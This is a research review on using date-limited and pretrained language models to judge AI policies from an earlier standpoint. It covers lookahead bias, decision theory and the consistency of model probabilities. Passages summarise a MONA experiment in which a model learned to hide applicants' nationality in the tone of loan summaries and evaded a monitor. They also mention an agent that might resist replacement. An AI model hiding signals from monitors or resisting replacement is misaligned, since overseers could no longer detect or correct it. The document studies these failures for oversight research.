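Economists have a practical reason to want models limited to the information available at an earlier date. A model that appears to forecast 2022 inflation from a 2021 statement may be reproducing what was in its training data, an error known as lookahead bias. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models*, a December 2026 survey, describes two remedies. Researchers can remove names and other identifying details from the text, so that the model can't match it to its training data, or they can train a model only on text from before the period in question.

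Several families of date-limited models now exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also lists TiMaGPT (cutoffs from 2011 to 2022), ChronoGPT (a version for every year from 1999 to 2024) and Ranke-4B (cutoffs from 1913 to 1946). In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions, switching off every network whose slice ended after the date of the question. This reduced errors involving knowledge of the future by up to 15%.

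Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. An old book may have a modern introduction, and a modern document may carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's data for anachronisms, yet the model can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of leakage. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913, then asked it and other historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The table counts an answer as correct if it showed real knowledge of the event, even if it gave the wrong year.

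| Model, after training to follow instructions | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low figures for later events may understate the leakage, because these models also fail to recall much of what they were supposed to learn. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as readily as legitimate ones, its training text would have covered about 3% of the later events. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running periodicals that a library had catalogued under the year of their first issue. They also note that their test would miss leaked social values.

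Post-training can also reintroduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to judge and improve talkie's conversation, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this stage. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using a language model to discard any post-training example that mentions real people, dates or events. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word in their example answers, apart from a short list of function words, to come from a source passage written before 1914.

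An early cutoff also makes a model less capable. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a modern model little more than half its size. Talkie did worse on average than a modern model that Levine and colleagues trained with the same design and amount of computation. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Bad scans probably account for part of the rest. In their experiments, training on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Better scanning would help, and they estimate that well over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text could be collected, compared with the 260 billion that talkie used.

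### Earlier checkpoints and smaller models

An overseer could instead use an early checkpoint, a version of an ordinary model saved early in its training, which in Young's terms has updated on fewer documents. But developers usually shuffle their training text, so an early checkpoint has been trained on a little text about every period rather than on everything up to some date. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) summarises earlier research that found models memorise more of a text the more often it is repeated. An early checkpoint may therefore have learned who won a famous election but not the specialised knowledge needed to judge a policy, which is the opposite of what an overseer needs if they want the election left open.

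Smaller models memorise less overall, but they may still remember the facts that matter. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They scored each model by how often it would rank a strong quarter above a weak one, so blind guessing scores 50%. Some models whose training had stopped too early to know most of the answers still scored as high as 64%, because they had general expectations about different periods. Six of seven modern models did better than a date-limited model on the same questions, which is good evidence that they remembered answers. But the study couldn't show that the larger modern models remembered more than a 1.55-billion-parameter model whose training also covered the whole period.

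Their results also suggest that the memory may not always matter much. When the models read central bank documents as part of a growth-forecasting system, any advantage from knowing the outcome was a few per cent, too small for the test to detect. An overseer can't assume the effect will be small, because a single remembered fact can determine the outcome of a bargain.

She might try to remove particular facts from the model, which researchers call *unlearning*. One method trains the model to give a false alternative answer. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that this method damages unrelated knowledge considerably more than other methods do. The method also teaches the model a wrong answer, while an updateless judge wants the model to be uncertain which answer is right.

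### Asking a model to forget

The simplest method is to prompt a current model to reason as if it were an earlier date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on three kinds of knowledge. When instructed to ignore everything after a cutoff, three models gave the earlier answer to about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who was president, and moved towards the older meaning of about 70% of words whose meaning had changed. But they succeeded on only 19.2% of questions where a later event had changed the answer but was not itself the answer. For example, if a model is asked from the standpoint of 2018 when the Tokyo Olympics will take place, the correct answer is 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened.

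An overseer should worry most about that third kind of question. She will ask the judge whether a policy is good, not how the coin landed, but how it landed will still affect the answer indirectly.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested the probabilities that models give. They gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. Of these questions, 201 were settled before any of the models finished training, and 276 after all of them had. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If the instruction worked, the models would score equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in scores.

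Early forecasts by people on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, which suggests the older questions weren't much easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, a period before one model's cutoff and after the other's. The model with the later cutoff scored 0.136 and the other scored 0.204, though the two were about equally good at forecasting events after both cutoffs.

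The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and international affairs, probably because elections and wars get far more coverage. Unfortunately, large bargains are likely to depend on the most memorable events.

Reading the models' reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Models trained specifically to reason wrote explanations that didn't mention later events 98.8% of the time, yet their remaining gap was larger than that of other models (0.097 against 0.067). Measuring success by what a model mentions is therefore risky. *TEMPO* (2026) describes training a model to respect a cutoff, which changes the model more than a prompt does, but its leakage score counts the claims that cite later information, so a model could score well and still use what it remembers.

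*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* seems to contradict Li and colleagues on reasoning models. On its questions about causes, reasoning models did much better than other models, with success rates of 48% to 72%. But the tests differ. A model can succeed at choosing between two answers by working out which one a person in 2018 would give. An overseer needs probabilities, and these can drift towards the truth without the model making any such choice.

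*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares how models answer when told to act as if they didn't know something with how they answer when they actually don't know it. Christian and Mazor gave two models decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. For GPT-4.1, adding these details moved the log-odds of a "yes" by 3.85 on average. Telling it to answer as if it didn't know them increased the difference to 9.24, taking it further from the answers it gave without them. Letting the model send the question, with the details removed, to a fresh copy of itself did work.

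An overseer can use the same method to keep a judge ignorant of whatever an agent observes after deployment, by leaving those observations out of the judge's input. This is only half of what she needs, because it can't remove facts already in the judge's weights. For those, the nearest equivalent of a fresh copy is a model trained without them.

### How far should the judge update?

An overseer who recovers an earlier standpoint may not want to keep it forever. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case where Omega asks for $100 every week because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week instead. Under the original prior, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth payment.

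He proposes a condition called *Eventual Learning*. Let P_n be the agent's beliefs after n observations. At time t, the agent chooses its policy updatelessly using the prior P_f(t), where f(t) may lag behind t but must grow without limit, so every fact eventually enters the prior.

Suppose the lag is 52 weeks. The agent pays Omega $5,200 over the first year and then stops, because its prior now includes the coin's result. If Omega instead tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because this week's result won't enter its prior for another year. Demski wants the agent to behave this way in both cases. But the condition doesn't specify the lag, and an agent with no lag satisfies it while being fully updateful. Demski uses the condition mainly to show that updateless agents can fail to learn, and doesn't claim that rational agents must obey it.

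Date-limited models would make such a lag practical. For each central bank document, Arunkumar and colleagues used the ChronoGPT version whose training ended the year before, and an overseer could judge each year's policies the same way.

The standard objection to any updating is that it brings back *dynamic inconsistency*, in which an agent makes plans that it will later refuse to carry out. In the first week, the agent with a 52-week lag can foresee that it will stop paying. Stopping is a mistake according to its current prior, so it has a reason to rewrite itself to pay forever. Demski replies that no known theorem shows that updateless agents avoid this problem and would leave their own design alone. An updateless agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance, or because it could see that it was failing to learn.

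This reply weakens the case for never updating, but it doesn't remove the incentive he was asked about. That incentive would matter to an overseer who replaced the judging model every year. Next year's model will reject some bargains that this year's model rates highly, so this year's model might approve a policy under which the agent resists the replacement.

Demski's better argument is a thought experiment about choosing a prior for an AI that already has the correct utility function. In it, even a Bayesian who opposes updating ends up wanting the AI to update about which prior is right. An overseer choosing between a model trained on data up to 1930, one trained on data up to 2020 and a current one is uncertain in the same way, and has no reason to make her first choice permanent.

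Another approach limits how much the agent gives up in the real world for the sake of worlds that never happened. In Demski's example, the agent has $500, Omega will ask five times, and the two branches bargain by maximising the product of their final wealth.

| Payments | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
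| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. This approach doesn't require deciding when to update, but it still needs a judge that gives real weight to the heads branch, and a model trained on text about the tails result may not.

A commenter on Demski's post suggests staying updateless about the physical world while learning freely about logic. This would suit pretrained models, since their knowledge of mathematics would do no harm and only their knowledge of events would need a cutoff. But an AI that followed this rule would refuse Omega's bet on a digit of pi once it knew the digit, and Demski's human wanted the AI to pay in that case.

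### When a new possibility comes to mind

A judge with an early standpoint may be unaware of some possibilities, which is different from thinking them unlikely. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that early AI systems will commit to policies while still unaware of such possibilities, because in some conflicts whoever commits first has the advantage.

Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and responds in his own interest. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, he swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. So she commits to daring. It hasn't occurred to her that some drivers are crazy and dare regardless, in which case she crashes and gets −10. She thinks of this possibility only when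 she sees the other driver dare.

When a new possibility comes up, a *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to its plan, while an *open-minded* one asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the start and follows the policy that is best under the revised prior. If the probability of a crazy driver is p, always daring is worth −10p, so Alice should swerve if p is above 10%. If she is open-minded and decides that she should have started with p at 50%, she swerves.

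If Alice decides that she should have started with a 5% probability that the other driver is crazy, daring is worth −0.5 and swerving −1, so she dares. But a driver who could predict this and still dared must be crazy, so Alice is about to crash. Unlike in ordinary updating, she has revised her prior to include crazy drivers without conditioning it on having met one.

Open-mindedness can also be exploited. A normal driver who knows that Alice will think of crazy drivers and swerve can dare on purpose, and Alice then loses 1. Macé and colleagues consider a version in which Alice doesn't revise her prior in such cases, but they prefer the exploitable version because the alternative can commit her to a policy that looks bad under her own revised prior.

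They leave open how to choose the revised prior. One proposal keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed, but critics object that a new possibility can affect how the old ones compare. An overseer could describe the missing possibility in a language model's input, without giving evidence for it, and ask for all the probabilities again. This would let the relative probabilities of the old possibilities change too, though a model may well treat the mere mention of a possibility as evidence for it.

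## How would a pretrained model be used to judge a policy?

A pretrained language model assigns probabilities to text, but an overseer needs the expected value of a policy. The model contains neither the list of world states nor the utility function that Demski's rule requires. In the greenhouse example, the model can estimate how likely a grower's diary is to read "no frost damage" given a description of the heater's rule. But the diary might read that way because the plants survived, because nobody checked them, or because the diary is fictional.

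Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare a model's training data to the view through a camera. The model predicts what the camera will show, and its input can only be things the camera could have shown. If a thief steals a diamond from a vault and puts a screen in front of the camera, the picture is the same as if the diamond were still there. An overseer who always chose the policy with the best predicted picture might get a world that only looks good.

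*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes closing this gap during training. A preliminary step would record most documents in the form "this source claimed x", and the model would estimate separately whether x is true. The overseer could then ask for the probability of frost damage itself. The paper lists requirements for the preliminary step but does not give a finished algorithm. With an ordinary pretrained model, there are three main ways to get from text to a verdict, and each takes its utility function from a different source.

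### Sampling stories about the outcome

The overseer can describe the situation and the policy in the model's input, have the model write what happens next, and score the result. She repeats this many times and averages the scores, then does the same for a rival policy. With n continuations s₁ to sₙ, her estimate of the value of policy f is

V(f) ≈ (1/n) Σ U(sᵢ).

For the greenhouse, U could subtract $20 if the heater ran and $100 if the crop froze.

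The input has to include only information available from the overseer's standpoint. In Omega's game, the stories should begin before the coin toss, so that the coin lands heads in about half of them and tails in the rest. If the input mentions that the coin landed tails, every story about an agent that pays ends in a loss, and the overseer has unintentionally judged the policy from the posterior.

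Few outcomes are this easy to score. Usually a person or another model has to read each story and rate it, so the utility function is the reader's. The reader rates only the story, so anything it leaves out about the world doesn't affect the rating.

An overseer can't describe a policy in a paragraph if it is a large neural network, but can run it inside the story. The model produces an observation, the policy responds with an action, and the model produces the next observation. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team did this with robot policies in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They fine-tuned a pretrained video model to predict what a robot's four cameras would show after given movements. Eight policies then acted in the generated video for eight seconds at a time, and people scored each attempt as a success or failure. The simulation ranked the policies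 accurately, but its success rates were lower than those of the real robots. It is therefore good enough for choosing between policies, but not for checking whether a policy meets a required success rate, such as 95%.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, had a vision-language model do the scoring, and the relative rankings again held up. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), however, some video models ranked two robot policies in the wrong order when the researchers cut generation to two steps. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits errors in the simulation.

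### Predicting the overseer's verdict

The overseer can also have the model predict her decision instead of the policy's outcomes. The input describes the policy and ends with words such as "After studying this rule, the grower decided to", and she compares the model's probabilities for "approve" and "reject". *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early use of this method in training. The researchers showed a model, typically one that had only been pretrained, two answers to a request and a principle for choosing between them. They then used its probabilities for "A" and "B" as training labels.

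Nobody has to write down a utility function, because the predicted verdict combines the overseer's beliefs and values. This fits Demski's argument that a person's choices reveal beliefs and values only in combination. But the probability of approval is not an expected value. A model might assign a 90% probability to her approving a policy that saves $5 and an 80% probability to her approving one that saves $5,000. To compare the policies, she should have the model predict a rating or price for each.

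The answer also depends on whose verdict the model predicts. When Hubinger and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it appeared to attempt one. An overseer who wants the model to predict her considered judgement therefore has to describe someone who has considered the matter, or it may predict a hurried commenter's verdict instead.

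*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested, in a text game about household tasks, whether a model judges options better if it first imagines what each would lead to. At each of 1,590 decisions, a model rated four actions. The table shows how often it gave the best action the highest rating.

| Model | Rating the actions alone | With its own predicted outcomes | With the true outcomes |
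|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.7% | 66.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.3% | 85.2% | 93.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.3% | 85.3% | 93.3% |

The models could use correct information about outcomes, but their own predictions gave them no new information. The Llama model did gain 5 points from the Qwen model's predictions. Over full games, writing predictions raised the Qwen model's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, but notes that only repeated its earlier observations produced two thirds of that gain. These are fairly small models predicting one step ahead. If the result holds more widely, an overseer gains little by having one model both write the stories and score them.

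### Planning with a model of actions and observations

Some models learn from records that alternate between an agent's actions and its observations, which can include a numerical reward. Meulemans and colleagues describe ideal agents that plan with such a model. To judge a fixed policy, the overseer replaces the model's predictions of the agent's actions with the actions the policy would choose, and keeps the predictions of what the agent would then observe. The policy's value is the expected total reward, usually with less weight on later rewards.

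The utility function is therefore the reward signal, which is itself part of what the camera shows. If a heater controller earns rewards for high thermometer readings, it can warm the thermometer and let the crop freeze, and the model would correctly predict a high reward. Hubinger and colleagues think that planning directly on predicted observations probably requires some access to the model's internal representation of the world. A person reading stories about the same controller might notice that it had warmed the thermometer, if the stories mentioned it.

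### Conditioning on a policy and putting it into effect

All three methods can go wrong if the model treats the policy as evidence about the circumstances in which it was chosen. Suppose the model was trained on records from growers who heated their greenhouses only after low thermometer readings, and the records omit those readings. The nights without heating were mostly warm, and only 1.2% of the unheated nights had frost, compared with 10% of all nights. If the overseer conditions on the heater staying off, the model will predict very little frost.

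She should instead *intervene*, which means setting the heater's behaviour from outside without changing the probability of each kind of weather. The table shows the expected cost per night calculated both ways.

| Policy | Cost by conditioning | Cost by intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Never heat | $1.22 | $10.00 |
| Heat only after low readings | $4.60 | $4.60 |
| Always heat | $20.00 | $20.00 |

Conditioning makes never heating look like the best policy, although it costs more than twice as much as following the thermometer. The model is right about the records, but conditioning wrongly treats the new rule's inaction as evidence of warm weather, even though the rule ignores the weather.

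Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give the general calculation. Let θ be the hidden factor, a the action and o the outcome. Then

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ | a),

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ),

where do(a) means that someone sets the action from outside. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who was told where the prize was, but the data don't include this information. Every box the expert opened contained the prize, so the model expects the prize with probability 1 whichever box it chooses. The correct answer is one half.

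Predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the answer of 1 would be correct. But when no relevant factor is hidden, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. For a robot working at a table, four camera views probably capture nearly all the relevant factors. With a text model, the overseer can describe everything the agent observes and how it chooses. If she writes that someone has disconnected the heater, that gives a good model no reason to predict a warm night.

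She may want to keep some of the inferences that an intervention removes. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, intervening on an agent's choice discards the evidence that choice gives about what the copy will choose. In Omega's game, changing the agent's policy before Omega makes its prediction changes the prediction, but changing only the final action does not.

### What a policy suggests about its author

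A text predictor also infers what kind of world would contain the text it is given. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model told that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow can infer that the treasure is there today. Similarly, a rule that heats a greenhouse every night suggests a cold climate, and a rule that gives an AI control of a power grid suggests a society that trusts AIs, or a work of fiction. The model's judgment of a policy therefore mixes the policy's effects with the circumstances in which people would adopt it.

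This problem is worst for improbable policies. Hubinger and colleagues consider a present-day document that contains a full solution to the alignment problem. A model might find this so unlikely that it infers something strange, such as that a malign superintelligence has tricked everyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a conditional probability is undefined if its premise has a probability of effectively zero, and suggests that an AI safeguard could refuse such questions. Refusing is cautious, but it could rule out good policies merely because nobody has tried anything like them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding dates, web addresses and supporting documents so that the model treats the text as real. Each addition is also evidence about the world, so it moves the judge away from the prior the overseer meant to use.

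The model also infers how competent the agent is. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. Suppose a model is trained only on players who choose at random. Of those who started with a diamond, 25% won, compared with 50% of those who started with a heart. The model rates a heart as the better first move because it predicts that a player who starts with a diamond will probably make a mistake later.

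An overseer can avoid this error by describing the whole policy, since the players who happened to choose three diamonds always won. Douglas and colleagues instead avoid it by repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions, which they prove leads to the best policy in the long run. This has a drawback for an updateless overseer, because a judge retrained on an agent's actions no longer has the overseer's original prior.

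### Whose decision theory does the agent follow?

Even if the model predicts well, the overseer has to know whether its scores come from conditioning on an action or intervening on it, because the agent may adopt the same approach. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld 2019) studies an agent that chooses the action it expects to get the highest score from an overseer, which scores each action by its expected utility. The overseer and the agent can each use evidential decision theory, which conditions on the action, or causal decision theory, which intervenes on it.

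Oesterheld uses Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a second box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one. Under evidential decision theory, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. According to causal decision theory, taking both always gives $1,000 more because the contents are already fixed.

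The result depends on what the overseer sees before giving the score.

| What the overseer sees | Causal agent, evidential overseer | Evidential agent, causal overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The money | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Only the action | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |

If the overseer sees the money, the score reflects it, and the agent uses its own decision theory to pursue the money. If she sees only the action, the score depends on what she thinks the action implies. Even a causal agent then takes one box to get a high score from an evidential overseer, because its action causes the score. Oesterheld concludes that an overseer who wants her own decision theory to prevail must give the score before making new observations. Scores given this early will be less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. His proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has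 a model of the world, but choosing a policy can count as a single decision.

If a pretrained model gives the scores in advance, the agent takes on the model's decision theory, possibly without anyone having chosen it. Sampled stories and joint models of actions and observations give evidential scores by default, because they work by conditioning. If the model instead predicts someone's verdict on the policy, the score follows that person's decision theory. Since people disagree about Newcomb's problem, a predicted probability of approval may average over evidential and causal decision theory.

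Scoring a policy after the outcome would let the agent's own theory determine the score. It would also give up updatelessness, because the score would already reflect how Omega's coin had landed.

### How many samples does a verdict take?

Suppose readers approve of about half the stories about each of two policies, and the true approval rates differ by 5 percentage points. With n stories per policy, the standard error of the measured difference is √(0.5/n), so the true difference equals two standard errors when n is 800. With that many stories, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,600 stories per policy. If the true rates differed by 1 point, the difference would equal two standard errors at 20,000 stories per policy instead of 800.

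Ruling out rare disasters takes more stories. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n stories is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 stories, so seeing no failures in that many shows with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. If one story contained a failure, the overseer would need about 47,000 stories to show the same thing. These figures cover only failures that appear in the model's stories and that the reader recognises, so they don't account for a disaster to which the model wrongly assigns almost no probability.

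At 2,000 words each, 30,000 stories come to 60 million words. That is feasible for one important policy but not for every candidate in a large search, and Demski's case for policy approval relied partly on an AI searching through far more plans than a human could.

Predicted verdicts take much less computation, because the overseer can read the probabilities directly. Chen and Chen calculated each average rating from the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9, which gives the same result as sampling infinitely many ratings. If the model reasons in writing first, the overseer can't do this in one step, because different samples of reasoning can lead to different verdicts.

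Judging a policy also takes less computation than finding one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text models used for planning, points out that the computation needed to search further ahead grows exponentially. With ten possible actions at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences. A fixed policy chooses the action at each step, so the overseer only needs to simulate what follows from its choices.

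### What existing graders can do

Language models already grade the actions of other models during training. Developers also penalise agents for straying from a pretrained model's behaviour, but that restrains an agent without judging its policy. The method closest to policy approval is *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn early steps that make later scores misleading. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train each step separately. The reward for a step is its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the results. The agent then has no incentive to learn a long plan unless the plan's steps make sense to the overseer.

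In one test, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without information about nationality.

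Basing approval on sampled outcomes can bring back the hidden signals. In a variation on this test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with a simulation, in which a frozen model made the loan decision and the result determined the approval. The signals returned because a summary that revealed the nationality to the frozen model did lead to higher scores.

Delegating the estimate to a better predictor carries a similar risk. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and forecast a high reward without mentioning that nobody would want it. A pretrained model could do the same if the overseer asks what score a policy will get. It is safer to ask whether she would approve if she understood how the policy works.

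MONA's experiments are encouraging evidence for grading actions before their outcomes are known, although the language tasks had only two steps and the graders were not purely pretrained models. The method doesn't protect against a single bad action that the overseer rates highly. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, whose misbehaviour people can still detect and correct.

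It also doesn't test judging whole policies from a prior. A MONA grader assesses one step at a time, usually knowing what has happened so far. In Omega's game, such a grader would know that the coin had landed tails and would reward the agent for refusing to pay. Grading steps also doesn't show what the agent would do in situations that never came up. The Gemini Robotics team's simulations come closer, because they run the entire policy in scenes the researchers can vary. But each run lasts eight seconds, and the researchers could check the results on real robots.

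## Are a language model's probabilities consistent enough for the task?

A policy's expected value is a probability-weighted sum over possible outcomes, so the model's probabilities must be consistent with each other. Suppose an overseer asks how likely a $1,000 crop is to survive the winter under two heating rules. The model gives 0.60 for rule A and 0.50 for rule B, so she prefers A. She then asks about A separately for a cold winter and a mild one, which the model rates as equally likely. It gives the crop a 0.40 chance of surviving a cold winter and a 0.50 chance of surviving a mild one, which averages to 0.45. The crop's expected value is now $450 under A and $500 under B, so she prefers B.

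The model's answers about A break the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z),

where X is the outcome and z runs over the branches. An updateless overseer depends on this law too. To value a heater that responds to its thermometer, she needs the probability of frost after each reading, and these must average back to her prior. In the original greenhouse example they do: frost has a probability of 50% after a low reading (18% of nights) and 1.2% otherwise, which averages to 10%.

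A language model's probabilities obey the law of total probability across the stories it writes from a single prompt. The model gives each next word a definite probability, so the overall chance of a story in which the crop survives is the average of the chances in cold and mild winters, weighted by how likely each winter is. Inconsistency can appear when the overseer uses several prompts, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the answers will agree. Comparing two policies usually takes two prompts, and the model might give a cold winter a higher probability in one than in the other, even though heaters don't affect the weather.

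### Do the branches add up?

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested the law of total probability on seven recent models. Each question came with a short set of records, such as the past accuracy of news sources that disagreed about whether a factory would close. In separate conversations, the model gave the probability of the event, the probability of each state of a hidden factor (for example, whether one source was careful), and the probability of the event given each state. Potash compared the direct answer with the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each state, and measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The gap for rule A is 0.61.

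Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from a persistent gap that rewording doesn't remove. (The persistent figure gives large gaps more weight, so it can exceed the average.)

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Gaps above 0.5, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16 |
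| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 32 |

The best two models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to choose between policies whose success rates differ by 10 points, but not between policies that differ by one point. The gaps were almost zero when the records stated every number and the question was a simple calculation. They were largest for claims with several linked parts and only verbal evidence ("usually", "most sources are careful"), where Gemini averaged 0.64 and Haiku 0.80. Most questions about policies are more like these claims than like the simple calculations.

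Potash used only questions whose true probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, so the test gives no information about probabilities outside that range. The threshold in Omega's game is just under 1%, and an overseer worried about disasters may care about probabilities much smaller than that.

Two models also confused conditioning with intervening. When asked what share of batteries would keep their capacity if someone imposed slow charging on all of them, DeepSeek answered 67%, the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its answers for the separate branches implied the correct figure, 60.5%. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. The models otherwise answered such questions almost perfectly.

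In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for *Dutch books*, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own stated probabilities. For example, someone who gives two exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets, one on each outcome, that together return at most $1. When the researchers asked related forecasting questions in separate conversations, most of the model and rule combinations they tested allowed a Dutch book more than half the time. When they asked the questions within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

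An overseer could therefore ask about all her policies in one conversation. But the model may then make its later answers agree with its first, so a bad first answer could distort the rest.

### Do models learn from evidence as Bayes' rule requires?

A Bayesian's current probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, because if she expected new evidence to raise her estimate, she should raise it already. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates it with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company uses a language model to generate results for the other 50. The generated results add no information, so the model's prediction for patient 100 should on average match its prediction for patient 51.

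Falck and colleagues tested this with simple artificial data on models including Llama 2 and GPT-4. The property held over short runs, but predictions drifted over longer ones. This drift means that the model's distribution treats patient 100 differently from patient 51 for no good reason, although it doesn't violate the law of total probability. If an overseer samples long stories, the later parts could drift in the same way.

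Later work makes this look less damaging. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that when the order of examples changes a model's predictions, researchers can measure the departure from Bayes' rule as extra log-loss, rather than treat it only as evidence that the model isn't Bayesian. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Showing it five of its own independent answers beforehand removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

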